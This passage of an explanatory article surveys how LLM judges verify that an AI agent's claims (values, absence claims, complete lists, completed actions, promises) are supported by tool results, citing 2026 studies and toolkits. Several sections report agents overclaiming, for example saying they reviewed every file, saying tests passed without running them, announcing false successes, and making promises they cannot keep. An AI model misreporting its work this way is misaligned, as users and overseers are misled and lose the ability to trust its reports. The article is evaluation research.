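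The identifier cases barely improved. In these cases, the user wanted the number of a page scan, but the tool output contained only a document number. Almost every document number in the archive was also the scan number of an unrelated item, so using one as a scan number brought up the wrong page instead of an error message. Even when the output labelled the number as a document number, only 7 of 120 answers said that no scan number was available. Jeffries concludes that code has to enforce the difference by validating the identifiers.

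The experiment covers one production system, and Jeffries chose the cases because the defects were already known, so the rates don't show how common such defects are elsewhere. The 90 verdicts come from only 30 false answers. Each agent received a single tool output and couldn't make further calls, whereas a deployed agent might have investigated further.

The complete wording also mixed facts with instructions. In one search-limit case, it included both how much of the document the tool had searched and an instruction not to report the term as absent. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the facts and how much from the instructions.

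The obvious remedy is to correct the tools' output so that it states what the tool searched, whether it left out any matches, which values are estimates and what each identifier refers to. Jeffries also wrote a prompt that asks a coding agent to compare each tool's output text with what its code does. This check turned up twelve more defects in the archive's system and one in Hermes, an open-source agent whose file search cut long lines at 500 characters without a notice.

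Another option is to give the judge its own access to the database. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that judges with tools outperformed judges that read only the trace. Such a judge could find the other 4,752 documents from 1920. It would also find 5 March in the shop's records, so it would need a separate instruction to check whether the agent had ever seen that date.

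## What it takes to support different kinds of claim

How much evidence a claim needs depends on what kind of claim it is. One line of a tool result is enough to support a price, but a single order row can't show that a customer has no other orders. The table gives a test for eight kinds of claim, with invented examples from the online shop.

| Kind of claim | What the evidence must contain | Passes | Fails |
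|---|---|---|---|
| Copied value | The same value, attached to the same thing | "Order 1182 came to $84.50" | "Shipping cost $84.50" |
| Paraphrase | Text that means at least as much | "Your order is on its way" (status: "shipped") | "Your order is out for delivery" (same status) |
| Computed figure | Every input, and the calculation must be right | "The two orders came to $124.50" (results: $84.50 and $40.00) | "Your 14 orders came to $1,210" (no amounts returned) |
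| Motive or cause | A source that gives the reason, or good grounds for an inference that the answer presents as one | "The carrier blames snow for the delay" (the carrier's notice does) | "Snow delayed your parcel" (results: "delayed", and a snowy forecast) |
| Nothing found | A finished, uncapped search of every place the item could be | "You have no open returns" (full search of all returns, no matches) | The same sentence after the search timed out |
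| Complete list | Every item, and grounds for thinking there are no others | "These are your three open orders" (result: "3 of 3") | The same sentence when the tool returns at most three |
| Completed action | A tool call that does it, with the right inputs, and a result that reports success | "I've cancelled order 1182" (a successful cancellation call) | The same sentence after only a lookup |
| Promise | A way to keep it, which the agent has set in motion | "I'll email you when it arrives" (the agent set up an email alert) | The same sentence with no alert |

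### Values, paraphrases and calculations

A judge that only searches the trace for "$84.50" would pass the claim about shipping costs, so it also has to check what the number refers to. It should compare the values even when the label is right. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that retrieved an Amazon spending total of $1,832.48 but saved a report with a total of $1,147.

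A paraphrase can be weaker than its source but not stronger, and it must not change who said what. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) deals with teams of agents that read each other's messages. Its judge prompt has one label for an agent that adopts a wrong value, for example by planning a trip to the wrong city, and another for an agent that only reports a teammate's wrong value. Without the second label, a judge may penalise an agent for pointing out a teammate's mistake.

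To check a computed figure, the judge has to redo the calculation, and it may make the same mistake as the agent. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested four mid-sized models as agents in a simulated bank. One rule let customers withdraw from a loan within 14 days of signing, and the agents often miscounted the days. In one setup, a second copy of the same model reviewed each action and message before it took effect. This lowered the overall share of cases with a rule violation from 9.6% to 6.4%, but the agents handled 66.7% of the loan withdrawal cases correctly with or without the reviewer. Huyut suggests that the reviewer made the same date error. The models ran with reasoning switched off, so a stronger judge may do better.

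### Motives and causes

Suppose an agent finds three emails from Alice about a deadline. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) sorts claims by how the agent could know them, and treats "Alice seems worried about the deadline" as an inference. The emails can support this claim if they give reason to think she is worried and the agent words it as its own interpretation. One of the errors Basu inserts into test answers is to present "Alice is worried about the deadline" as a fact stated in the emails.

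Two events happening together doesn't establish that one caused the other. If a parcel is late on the day of a snowstorm, an agent can reasonably say the delay was "perhaps because of the snow", but not that the snow caused it. The simplest way to support a causal claim is to find a source that states the cause and attribute the explanation to it. A judge can then check the claim against the source like any other paraphrase.

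### Why absence is hard to support

To support "there is an open return", an agent needs one row. To support "there are no open returns", it needs to know that none of the rows it could have missed is an open return. An empty result is therefore only as good as the search behind it. If $p$ is the chance that the item exists before the search, and $r$ is the chance that the search would find it if it did, then after an empty result

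$$P(\text{exists} \mid \text{empty}) = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)}.$$

If $p$ is 50% and the search would find the item 95% of the time if it exists, an empty result leaves a 5% chance that it exists. If the search would find it only 60% of the time, the chance is 29%. If the agent searched the wrong place, $r$ is zero and the chance is still 50%.

The trace usually doesn't contain $r$. It shows the query and the empty result, but it may not show which records the tool covers, whether the search terms match how the records are written, or whether the tool stopped at a cap. The judge needs this information from the tool's documentation or the developer.

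*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), which proposes written contracts for agents in companies, gives the example of an agent that reports "no outage" when it couldn't reach the monitoring data. To prevent this, the paper proposes that the software label each lookup as resolved, empty, failed or out of date. Under this scheme, a failed lookup never supports a negative claim, and an empty one supports it only if the source's coverage is good enough. Basu's checker requires only that the cited tool call returned no results. This catches an agent that reports "nothing found" when there were results, but it would pass an empty search of the wrong folder.

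*Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026) sets a much higher standard for showing that someone never fulfilled an obligation. The checker must check every page of the record it was given and find no evidence on any of them that the person fulfilled it. The obligation must also have a deadline, since otherwise the person might still fulfill it. Even then, the checker may miss something that happened through a channel nobody recorded.

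An agent can avoid much of this by claiming less. "I found no open returns from the past month" requires only a search of the past month, while "you have no open returns" requires a search of all returns. A judge should compare what the sentence covers with what the search covered.

### Complete lists and complete reviews

A claim that a list is complete contains an absence claim, because it implies that nothing else belongs on it. The claim can fail even when every item is correct, as with the capped archive search that Jeffries studied.

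After an exhaustive search, agents often leave out the warning that would make their answer accurate, which is that the search might be incomplete. *MExAS* (2026), a study of such searches, examined the final messages of 300 runs. The warning appeared in 16 of the 200 runs with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in 72 of the 100 runs with Claude Opus 5.5. In one of those 16 Codex runs, the agent reported that it had individually reviewed only 6,150 of 145,478 records. A judge can check that statement against the trace, and the user can use it to decide how far to trust the list.

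"I reviewed every file" is easier to check, because the developer knows which files there were. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five review tasks with 100 to 519 files or documents each. A program counted a file as touched if at least one line unique to that file appeared in the tool results. Even under this lenient rule, the agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of the 1,140 runs.

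A judge then read the agent's final reply and report, along with the program's list of touched and untouched files. It didn't need the trace, because it only had to classify what the agent had said about its coverage. The agent explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of the 774 incomplete runs, didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in 19.6%. In the runs with a false claim, the agent missed 58.2% of the defects that the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% in runs where it touched every file.

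### GroundEval

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) applies a similar idea to absence claims, using a program that compares an agent's searches with a list of places it should have searched. To set it up, a developer runs the agent and records its tool calls and answer. From this record, the program drafts a "contract" that specifies what the agent must check, which sources are in scope and which dates apply. A person corrects the draft, and code then scores runs against it without a judge.

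There are three kinds of question, which Flynt calls tracks.

| Track | Sample question | What the evidence path needs | Weight of answer / path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Did anyone write a postmortem for this escalation? | A search of all the expected places | 0.30 / 0.70 |
| Perspective | Could Morgan have known on 5 March that this customer might leave? | Only sources that Morgan's role could open, dated 5 March or earlier | 0.40 / 0.60 |
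| Counterfactual | Would an earlier fix have brought the postmortem forward? | Records of both cause and effect, joined by an identifier such as a ticket number | 0.50 / 0.50 |

Each run gets an answer score $S_{\text{ans}}$, for whether the final answer matches the event log, and a path score $S_{\text{path}}$, for whether the agent gathered its evidence properly. With the weights from the table, the combined score is

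$$S = (w_a S_{\text{ans}} + w_p S_{\text{path}})(1 - v)^2,$$

where $v$ is the rate of violations, such as opening a document that the person in the question had no right to see. The separate scores matter because an agent can correctly answer that nobody wrote a postmortem after looking in only one of the places where it might be.

Flynt tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 96 questions about a simulated company with 72 people, nine systems such as Slack and Jira, and 22,530 recorded events. The agent answered each question once with search tools and once from the question alone.

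| Track | Answer score without tools | Answer score with tools | Path score with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.487 | 0.359 | 0.421 |
| Perspective | 0.200 | 0.214 | 0.637 |
| Counterfactual | 0.220 | 0.063 | 0.357 |

On two of the three tracks, the agent did worse with tools than without them. This result comes from one model on a small set of questions, but it fits the idea that a shallow search can mislead an agent more than not searching.

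In the Perspective example, the agent was asked whether Patty, who works in HR, could have known about a design discussion. It answered yes because Patty had attended another meeting with the same people. Under the contract the answer was no, because the discussion was in a set of meeting transcripts that HR staff can't open. The agent opened such transcripts itself, and the program counted seven violations. These should have lowered the combined score, but the reported 0.230 is 0.6 × 0.384, the weighted path score with no deduction.

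In the Counterfactual example, the agent had to decide whether an incident led to a summary of contacts with an outside party. It opened the incident's ticket, which listed a Slack thread connecting the incident to the summary, but didn't open the thread. It then answered that there was no causal link because their topics were different. It scored 0.062 for the answer and 0.637 for the path.

### Can a judge detect a bad search?

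The paper's main example comes from the Silence track. The agent was asked whether a page involving Jamie had been created in Confluence, the company's wiki, on 2 March 2026. The page existed and was one of eleven documents on the contract's list of places to check. The agent never opened it and answered that there was no such page.

Flynt gave this response to two judges. Kimi-K2.6 scored it 0.9 and credited the agent with checking "all Confluence activity on that date". ChatGPT-5.5 scored it 0.85. The abstract contrasts these scores with a GroundEval score of 0.000, but that is only the answer score. The path score was 0.273 and the combined score was 0.191. GroundEval computes the answer score by comparing the answer with the event log, so a judge given the correct answer could have rejected the response too.

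The judges received only the question and the agent's prose answer, without the trace or the list of documents. Flynt concludes that judge-based evaluation can't detect such failures "by construction". This is true of judges with that input, and would be true of a person too, but the comparison includes no judge that could read the trace.

With the trace, a judge could have checked whether the agent went through all the Confluence activity for that date. To notice the missing page, it would probably also have needed the list of eleven documents. Flynt accepts in the introduction that a judge could verify the evidence path if it had the access rules, timestamps and expected search places, but argues that the verification would then depend mainly on the contract. That is a good argument for leaving this check to code, but it doesn't show that a judge would fail at it.

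Sanayei and colleagues tested judges with and without the trace. They built 637 pairs of runs by a personal assistant agent and planted a fault in one run of each pair. All the checkers below used GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Checker | What it could read | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autorubric | The agent's response | 51% | 68% |
| Autorubric with trace | The response and the full trace | 84% | 13% |
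| Sauron | The response, the trace and the final state of the user's data | 97% | 2% |

Autorubric flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones when it didn't have the trace, but caught most of the faults when it did. Sauron, the researchers' own system, looks up parts of the trace as it needs them and checks each finding against its source before relying on it. These results show that much of the failure in Flynt's example could come from what the judges were given to read. They don't show how well a judge would do on GroundEval's Silence questions, because the overall rates combine 13 types of planted fault and don't isolate incomplete searches.

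### Completed actions

An agent's own statements don't count as evidence. The judge prompt in *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test environment for agents that work with images, applies this rule to reports such as "Done!". The judge should look instead for a tool call that performs the action. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), one agent reported that all tests passed but had never run them. Its log contained only file reads and text searches through the test files.

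To check a claim about an action, the judge needs to see the inputs to the tool call as well as the fact that the call was made. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to send a new employee a welcome email with the staff handbook attached. The agent sent an email saying that the handbook was attached, but the judge noticed that the tool call contained no attachment.

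The largest study of false completion claims, Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), is much less encouraging about judges. Advani analysed 9,876 customer service runs from the benchmark tau2-bench, where code decides whether the agent left the database in the correct state. Advani searched the closing messages of the 1,730 failed runs for phrases such as "successfully" or "has been processed", and labelled 616 of the runs (36%) false successes. False successes made up almost half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently.

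Advani then tested how well five judge models could distinguish false successes from real ones. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more likely to have failed than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best judge reached 0.64 across five versions of the prompt, and adding the full task specification didn't help. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies reached about 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. Reviewing the 10% of runs that each method ranked as most suspicious would catch 72% of the false successes with the classifier and 13% with the best judge. But half of the classifier's flags would be false alarms, and it did much worse when trained on airline tasks and tested on retail ones, or the reverse.

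These results don't transfer directly to a judge that checks for support. The judges had to decide whether the agent had completed the user's task, which also depends on whether it understood the request and followed the shop's or airline's rules. The labels are also based on task completion, so if an agent refunds the wrong order and reports "your refund has been processed", the run counts as a false success even though the trace supports the sentence. The judges were also older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

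A second test used AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps, where the best judge reached only 0.54. The judges saw the agent's calls but not what the calls returned, so they couldn't tell whether an action had succeeded.

In Huyut's banking study, two judges checked something closer to support. They read the customer's messages and the agent's completed actions, lookups and replies, then marked whether a reply claimed an action that hadn't happened or denied one that had. Huyut coded 100 cases without seeing the judges' labels. Agreement with Huyut's codes, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give), was 0.75 for one judge and 0.90 for the other on false claims, and 0.81 and 0.92 on false denials. Huyut was the only coder and had to correct nine codes because the first coding sheet, like the first judge prompt, left out an identity check that the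 bank's software, rather than the agent, had run.

A rule-based check found false claims of completion in only 0.1% of runs in that study. The reverse error was common. In 26% of the 287 runs with a rule violation, both judges found that the agent had denied an action it had just carried out. Typically, it processed a late withdrawal from a loan and then told the customer that it couldn't. "I haven't processed it" is one of the easiest absence claims to check, because the bank's software logs every action the agent takes.

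Even a successful tool result can support a claim that is false. Some of the faults Sanayei and colleagues planted were actions that didn't change the user's data. Autorubric, given the full trace, flagged clean runs more often than runs with these faults, whereas Sauron separated the two perfectly by comparing the trace with the final data.

### Promises

A promise such as "I'll remind you tomorrow" depends on what the agent can do after it answers. Most agents stop until the user writes again, so an agent without a scheduler can't keep that promise. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls this an empty commitment. A promise can also be empty because the agent lacks the tool ("I'll email you the summary") or because it has no way to pass a request to the person who would have to act ("a colleague will call you back"). "Once you send the file, I'll review it" is different,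 since the user's next message will start the agent again.

If the agent has a suitable tool, it must also have used it. For example, "I'll remind you at 9" passes if the agent created a reminder before it answered. A judge therefore needs the trace, a list of the agent's tools, and a description of when the agent runs.

Tang and colleagues gave four small open-weight models 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and similar follow-ups. When the models had no tools and no information about when they would run, 37.2% of responses contained an empty commitment and another 8.7% falsely claimed that the agent had already done something. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% of its responses, although it was also the judge. When the small models had a scheduler, they still failed to call it for 7.6% of the promises that needed it.

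The researchers' checker uses a model to pick out the agent's promises and fixed rules to check whether the agent could keep them. It caught 92% of the failures that human annotators marked, but only 69% of its flags were correct. It often wrongly treated a polite refusal or a question as a promise. It also doesn't compare the tool call's inputs with the promise, so it would accept a reminder set for 9 p.m. as support for "I'll remind you at 9 a.m."

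"It will arrive by Friday" is a prediction about the carrier, and the agent can't make it true. The claim needs a delivery estimate from a tool, and the answer should present it as an estimate.

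## How a judge checks an answer, step by step

To check an answer claim by claim, a judge and the code around it go through six steps:

1. Collect the text the agent could read when it answered, and label each piece with its source.
2. Split the answer into claims.
3. Find the passages that bear on each claim.
4. Decide whether those passages support the claim, contradict it or don't mention it.
5. Quote the words that justify the verdict.
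6. Combine the verdicts into a result for the whole answer.

A developer can cover steps 2 to 5 with one call to a language model or make a separate call for each. *VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates these steps to evaluate agents that analyse data by writing code. One model call splits the answer into claims, a scoring rule picks the most relevant evidence for each claim, and another model call decides whether that evidence is enough to support the claim. Many tools skip the splitting and have the judge give a single verdict on the whole answer.

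### Which text counts as evidence

Every design counts tool results as evidence, but they differ on whether the rest of the conversation counts. The judge prompt in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) counts only the tool results that the agent itself received. ADK's *Evaluation Criteria*, the documentation for Google's toolkit for building agents, describes a judge that also reads the developer's instructions, the user's message and the tool descriptions. Instructions often contain facts, such as a shop's returns policy, and a judge that can't see them would flag a correct statement of the policy as unsupported.

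User messages are harder to classify. Phoenix, the evaluation toolkit from Arize, treats them as authoritative, just like tool results. This works when customers give their name or describe a fault, but a customer can be wrong about what an order cost. If the agent answers from a shop's records, it seems better for the judge to go by the tool result when it conflicts with what the customer said.

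Phoenix excludes the agent's own earlier statements from the evidence, but for ordinary data agents, Jin and colleagues include the agent's written reasoning along with its code and the results. If an agent makes up a total while reasoning and then puts it in the answer, the judge can find that total in the evidence.

Jin and colleagues' own system has a similar weakness. Its agent attaches a sentence to each value it computes, and these sentences later serve as the evidence. Code fills in the number, but the agent writes the words around it, and the researchers acknowledge that a misleading description can get through this stage. The judge found support for 87.6% of the system's claims, compared with 59.5% to 78.5% for the ordinary agents. Both results could overstate how well the data support the answers, since the agents wrote part of the evidence.

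TRACE, the framework from Kim and colleagues, keeps the agent's reasoning out of the evidence. It stores each tool call in an *evidence bank* as an entry

$$e_t = (a_t, i_t, o_t),$$

where $a_t$ is the tool the agent chose at step $t$, $i_t$ is the input and $o_t$ is the output. The bank after step $t$ is $\mathcal{E}_t = \{e_1, \dots, e_t\}$. Before each call, the agent writes a "thought" about what to do next, and the judge checks the thought at step $t$ against $\mathcal{E}_{t-1}$. A result that arrives later can't justify it.

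In the order 1182 example, the bank has one entry after the order lookup. Suppose the agent's next thought was "The order shipped on 5 March, so now I'll count the customer's other orders." The judge would flag the date at this step, so the developer would know that the agent invented the date before running the script.

Kim and colleagues compared this method with a judge that read the whole run as unstructured text. They inserted hallucinated thoughts into the runs and measured the share of steps that each judge labelled correctly. With the evidence bank, accuracy rose from 89.0% to 96.0% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 89.7% to 95.2% for Claude Sonnet 4, but it barely changed for o3-mini (94.68% to 94.69%). The comparison doesn't show whether the gains came from the tidier format, from leaving out the agent's thoughts or from checking one step at a time.

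The bank does contain some text by the agent, because the agent writes the tool inputs. Without them, the judge couldn't tell which order the status "shipped" refers to. However, an input only shows what the agent asked for. If the agent searches for "orders shipped on 5 March", the date in its query doesn't support a claim that order 1182 shipped that day.

### Splitting the answer into claims

Claim splitting became common in 2023. FActScore, a method for scoring generated biographies, splits a biography into short "atomic facts" and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. Ragas applied this to answers written from retrieved documents, checking the claims against those documents. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), a comparison of detection methods, notes that FActScore focuses narrowly on biographical knowledge. Later work has mostly kept the splitting step but changed how it works or what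 the judge compares the claims with.

A judge can check a claim by splitting it into questions. *DecomposeRL* (2026) trains a model to write these questions. For "order 1182 shipped on 5 March", they could be "Has the order shipped?" and "On what date?" The claim is supported if the answers confirm every part of it and refuted if any answer contradicts a part. Otherwise the verdict is "not enough information". Here the tool results show that the order shipped but not when, so the verdict is "not enough information", and the developer can see that the date is missing.

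ADK uses the simpler method of splitting the answer into sentences. This avoids the risk of rewording a claim, but one sentence can contain both a supported and an unsupported claim.

Models seem to be good at splitting an answer into claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 responses. Only one misstated the response, and another 13 (3.2%) made no sense without the surrounding text, for example because they used a pronoun instead of a name. A model can also return a list of claims that the software can't read. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) retries up to three times when this happens.

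The splitting instructions can cause errors even when the model follows them. Jin and colleagues tell the model to remove "purely rhetorical or hedging text". If the model removes "perhaps" from "the parcel is late, perhaps because of the snow", the judge receives a stronger claim than the agent made and may flag it, even though the agent presented it as a guess. A developer who wants the judge to take hedges into account has to keep them in the claims.

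The prompt in *RankJudge* (2026), a generator of test conversations for judges, contains another rule to avoid. Under this rule, the judge leaves out claims that something is absent unless the reference document directly contradicts them. That may be reasonable for a conversation about one document. But a judge checking a shop's agent would leave out "you have no open returns" in most cases where the agent had never searched for returns.

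### Finding passages and reaching a verdict

The judge can read all of a short trace for every claim. Doing this with a long trace takes a lot of computation, and Kim and colleagues cite research in which judges did worse on long, complex inputs. The alternative is to select passages first. Jin and colleagues score each piece of evidence by the numbers and words it shares with the claim and by whether one contains the other's exact text. The judge then sees only the highest-scoring pieces.

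Selecting evidence works well for copied values but less well for computed ones. When an agent correctly adds up five customers' revenue and reports $167,500, none of the five inputs contains that number, so the selection step may leave some of them out. The judge will then flag a correct total. Selection also works poorly for claims that a list is complete or that something does not exist, because their support can depend on every search the agent ran. It is safer to give the judge all the evidence for these claims.

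*Conformal Factuality Control* selects by similarity of meaning instead of shared words. It converts the question $x$, the claim $c$ and each retrieved document $d$ into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, measures how similar these are, and gives the claim the score

$$R(c) = \max_{d} \left[\mathrm{sim}(x,d)\cdot\mathrm{sim}(c,d)\right]_+,$$

where the subscript $+$ means that negative values count as zero. The score is high if some document is close to both the question and the claim. A language model first labels a set of claims, and the system uses those labels to choose a cut-off. After that, it can filter new answers by their scores without calling the judge. This is cheap, but similarity is a weak test for figures. "The order came to $48.50" would probably be about as similar to the lookup result as "The order came to $84.50".

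Three labels are usually enough for the verdict: supported, contradicted and not mentioned. A yes/no verdict merges the last two, which have different causes. If a lookup returned $84.50 and the answer gives $48.50, the claim is contradicted, probably because the agent miscopied the figure. If the evidence doesn't mention the claim, the agent may have guessed, or the supporting text may be missing from the log.

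ADK has five labels, adding "disputed" and "not applicable" to these three. Jin and colleagues instead ask two yes/no questions: is the evidence relevant to the claim, and is it sufficient? The status "shipped" is relevant to the 5 March claim but not sufficient.

A claim may also have one supported part and one unsupported part. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a rule that counts a claim as grounded only if the evidence supports all of it. Under this rule, "It shipped on 5 March" fails because the lookup shows that the order shipped but does not support the date.

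Requiring a judge to quote the evidence makes its verdict easier to check. Anthropic's *reduce hallucinations* recommends that a model review its own draft, find a direct quote for each claim and remove any claim without one. A judge can do the same with an agent's answer. A person can then compare the quote with the claim in a few seconds, and a program can confirm that the quoted words appear in the evidence. But a real quote may not support the claim. For example, "Total $84.50" appears in the lookup result but doesn't support a claim that shipping cost $84.50.

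### Combining the verdicts

The usual summary of the verdicts is the *support score*:

$$\text{support score} = \frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims}}.$$

Langfuse's *How to evaluate RAG faithfulness with LLM-as-a-judge* recommends having the judge return one entry per claim and calculating the score in code, so that the judge does no arithmetic. It also recommends setting the judge's temperature (which controls how random its output is) to zero, so that repeated checks of an answer agree.

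Another option is to fail an answer if it contains any unsupported claim. The two rules can rank agents in opposite orders, as in this invented example with 10 answers per agent and 10 claims per answer:

| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | One in every answer | All 10 in two answers, none in the others |
| Support score | 90% | 80% |
| Answers without an unsupported claim | 0% | 80% |

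Agent C has the better support score, but every one of its answers contains at least one unsupported claim, while eight of Agent D's answers are fully supported. The strict rule seems more useful for an agent that talks directly to customers, because a customer can't tell which of ten claims to ignore. The support score suits an agent whose drafts go to an editor, who can delete one bad sentence more easily than rewrite a whole answer.

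The strict rule penalises long answers. If each claim has an independent 2% chance of being unsupported, about 90% of answers with five claims pass, but only about 55% of answers with 30 claims do. The rule is therefore unfair for comparing an agent that gives short answers with one that gives long answers.

A developer who uses the support score also has to choose how to combine it across several answers. Jin and colleagues divide the total number of supported claims by the total number of claims, which gives long answers more weight. If one answer has 18 supported claims out of 20 and another has none out of two, this method gives 82%, while averaging the two answers' scores gives 45%.

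An agent can get a high support score and still give wrong answers. Jin and colleagues trained one version of their agent without complete example runs. The judge found support for 95.0% of that version's claims, a higher share than for the full version. But that version's accuracy on questions about tables was 6.2%, compared with 73.6% for the full version.

ADK's score is the percentage of sentences labelled "supported" or "not applicable", so pleasantries can raise it. Suppose the agent's answer about order 1182 is "Your $84.50 order shipped on 5 March and will arrive by Friday. It is one of 14 orders worth $1,210 in all." Each sentence contains an unsupported claim, and if the judge labels both unsupported, the score is 0%. Adding "Thanks for your message" and "Let me know if you need anything else" would raise it to 50%. Leaving such sentences out of the calculation solves this problem.

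### One verdict for the whole answer

Phoenix, Strands Agents and MLflow, an open-source platform for developing AI applications, all have judges that assess the response as a whole.

| | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | The conversation and tool results, but not the agent's own statements | "Grounded" or "hallucinated" |
| Strands Agents | All earlier messages and tool calls | Five levels, with a pass at the middle level |
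| MLflow | One retrieval result at a time | "Yes" or "no" for each retrieval result |

Phoenix counts an answer as grounded only if every claim in it is grounded. MLflow's check is similarly strict. In an example from Databricks' *Fundamento*, which documents MLflow's judge, the evidence is a statement that Paris is the capital of France. The answer "Paris, which has a population of 10 million people" gets a "no" because of the population figure.

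The Strands Agents toolkit's judge for text can pass a response that mixes supported and unsupported claims. Its judge for answers about images is stricter. According to Strands Agents' *Multimodal Faithfulness Evaluator*, a single hallucination fails the response. The two judges' pass rates are therefore not comparable.

MLflow's *RetrievalGroundedness judge* gives a separate verdict for each step that the trace labels as retrieval. This can go wrong when an answer combines several results. Suppose the agent had said only that the order came to $84.50 and was one of 14. The lookup result doesn't contain the number of orders, and the script's result doesn't contain the price. If the trace labels both tool calls as retrieval, the judge could return "no" twice, even though the two results together support the answer. MLflow's `is_grounded` function accepts any evidence the developer supplies,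 including all the tool results at once.

A single verdict needs only one model call, but the developer needs to know which claim failed. An older Arize prompt limited the judge to one word, "factual" or "hallucinated". The current Phoenix judge adds an explanation, and MLflow's judge lists the supported and unsupported statements with quotes from the evidence. *The Open Source Economic Index* combines a graded scale with lists of grounded and ungrounded claims. This is a reasonable compromise because a team can track the grade over time and use the lists to find errors.

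The tools also differ in how much inference they allow. Phoenix requires a claim to restate the evidence or follow necessarily from it. *RankJudge* also accepts reasonable inferences from several statements together. One common problem listed in the Strands documentation is that the judge rejects reasonable inferences, and the documentation suggests that the developer review the judge's instructions.

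Instructions on outside knowledge also vary. Phoenix allows ordinary general knowledge that doesn't contradict the conversation, *The Open Source Economic Index* treats it as neutral, and Langfuse advises rejecting a claim that the evidence neither states nor directly implies, even if it is true. Without such an instruction, the rule depends on the judge model and may change when the developer switches models.

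### A judge prompt for order 1182

The following prompt asks for one verdict per claim. It allows reasonable inferences but very little outside knowledge.

The judge receives numbered pieces of evidence and an agent's answer to a customer. It first lists every factual claim in the answer, including predictions and claims that something does not exist. It words each claim to make sense on its own and keeps words such as "about" and "perhaps". The evidence consists of tool results, the developer's instructions and the customer's messages. If a customer's message conflicts with a tool result, the judge goes by the tool result. Tool requests show only what the agent asked for, and the agent's own statements are not evidence. For each claim, the judge quotes the passage that comes closest to supporting or contradicting it, with its number, or writes "none" if no passage is relevant. It then labels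 the claim "supported" if a careful reader would accept all of it on this evidence, "contradicted" if the evidence conflicts with any part of it, and "not mentioned" otherwise. It labels widely known facts that do not concern this customer or order "general knowledge". The judge may also use arithmetic and the ordinary meaning of words, but no other outside knowledge. It returns one entry per claim, with the quote before the label, and does not calculate a score.

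The quote comes before the label so that the judge has to look for evidence before it decides. The evidence for order 1182 has four pieces:

- E1, customer's message: a question about order 1182
- E2, order lookup result: order number 1182, total $84.50, status "shipped"
- E3, tool request: a script that reads this customer's rows in the orders table
- E4, script result: "done, 14 rows read"

Applying the prompt by hand gives these verdicts:

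| Claim | Closest evidence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1182 came to $84.50. | "total $84.50" (E2) | Supported | The total belongs to order 1182. |
| Order 1182 shipped on 5 March. | "shipped" (E2) | Not mentioned | The result has a status but no date. |
| Order 1182 will arrive by Friday. | "shipped" (E2) | Not mentioned | The result has no delivery estimate. |
| Order 1182 is one of the customer's 14 orders. | "14 rows read" (E4) | Supported | The script read the customer's rows in the orders table. |
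| The customer's 14 orders are worth $1,210 in all. | "14 rows read" (E4) | Not mentioned | The result has no amounts. |

The support score is 2 out of 5, or 40%, and the answer fails under the strict rule. Phoenix's rule would label it "hallucinated". On the Strands scale, the answer fits both "mostly unfaithful with some grounded elements", which fails, and the mixed level, which passes.

The wrong total gets "not mentioned" and not "contradicted", because the judge has no amounts to compare it with.

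The verdict on the 14 orders is the most debatable. Some shops store one row per item, so an order for three items takes up three rows. Under Phoenix's rule that a claim must follow necessarily, a judge could reject the claim because 14 rows need not mean 14 orders. A rule that accepts reasonable inferences would allow it, since the table's name suggests that each row is one order. Both readings are sensible, and the developer can remove the ambiguity by changing the script to print "14 orders found" or by adding a description of the table to the evidence.

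Two other reasonable changes to the prompt would also affect the score. If the judge split claims more finely, it would separate "order 1182 has shipped", which is supported, from "it shipped on 5 March", which is not, and the score would rise to 3 out of 6. If it counted only statements about the present and past, it would skip the Friday delivery, and the score would be 2 out of 4. With the stricter reading of "14 rows read", the original score falls to 1 out of 5. Changing one rule at a time therefore gives support scores from 20% to 50%, but the judge flags the shipping date and the $1,210 total in every version, so the answer always fails under the strict rule.

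## How accurate the judges are

Current judges agree with people on most claims that the evidence clearly supports or clearly fails to support. They are much less consistent on claims that go slightly beyond the evidence.

### Clear claims and borderline ones

*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compares human and language model labels for the same claims from AI search answers. One annotator marked 46 of 101 claims as unsupported. Gemini 3 Flash flagged all 46 and GPT-5.2 flagged 45. Each also flagged five of the 55 supported claims.

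The judges agreed less often with another annotator, who labelled 102 other claims. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with this annotator on 90.2% of claims and GPT-5.2 on 82.4%, compared with 95.0% and 94.1% for the first annotator. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that this annotator accepted. The judges had a category for overstated claims, and the researchers think GPT-5.2 applied it to borderline cases.

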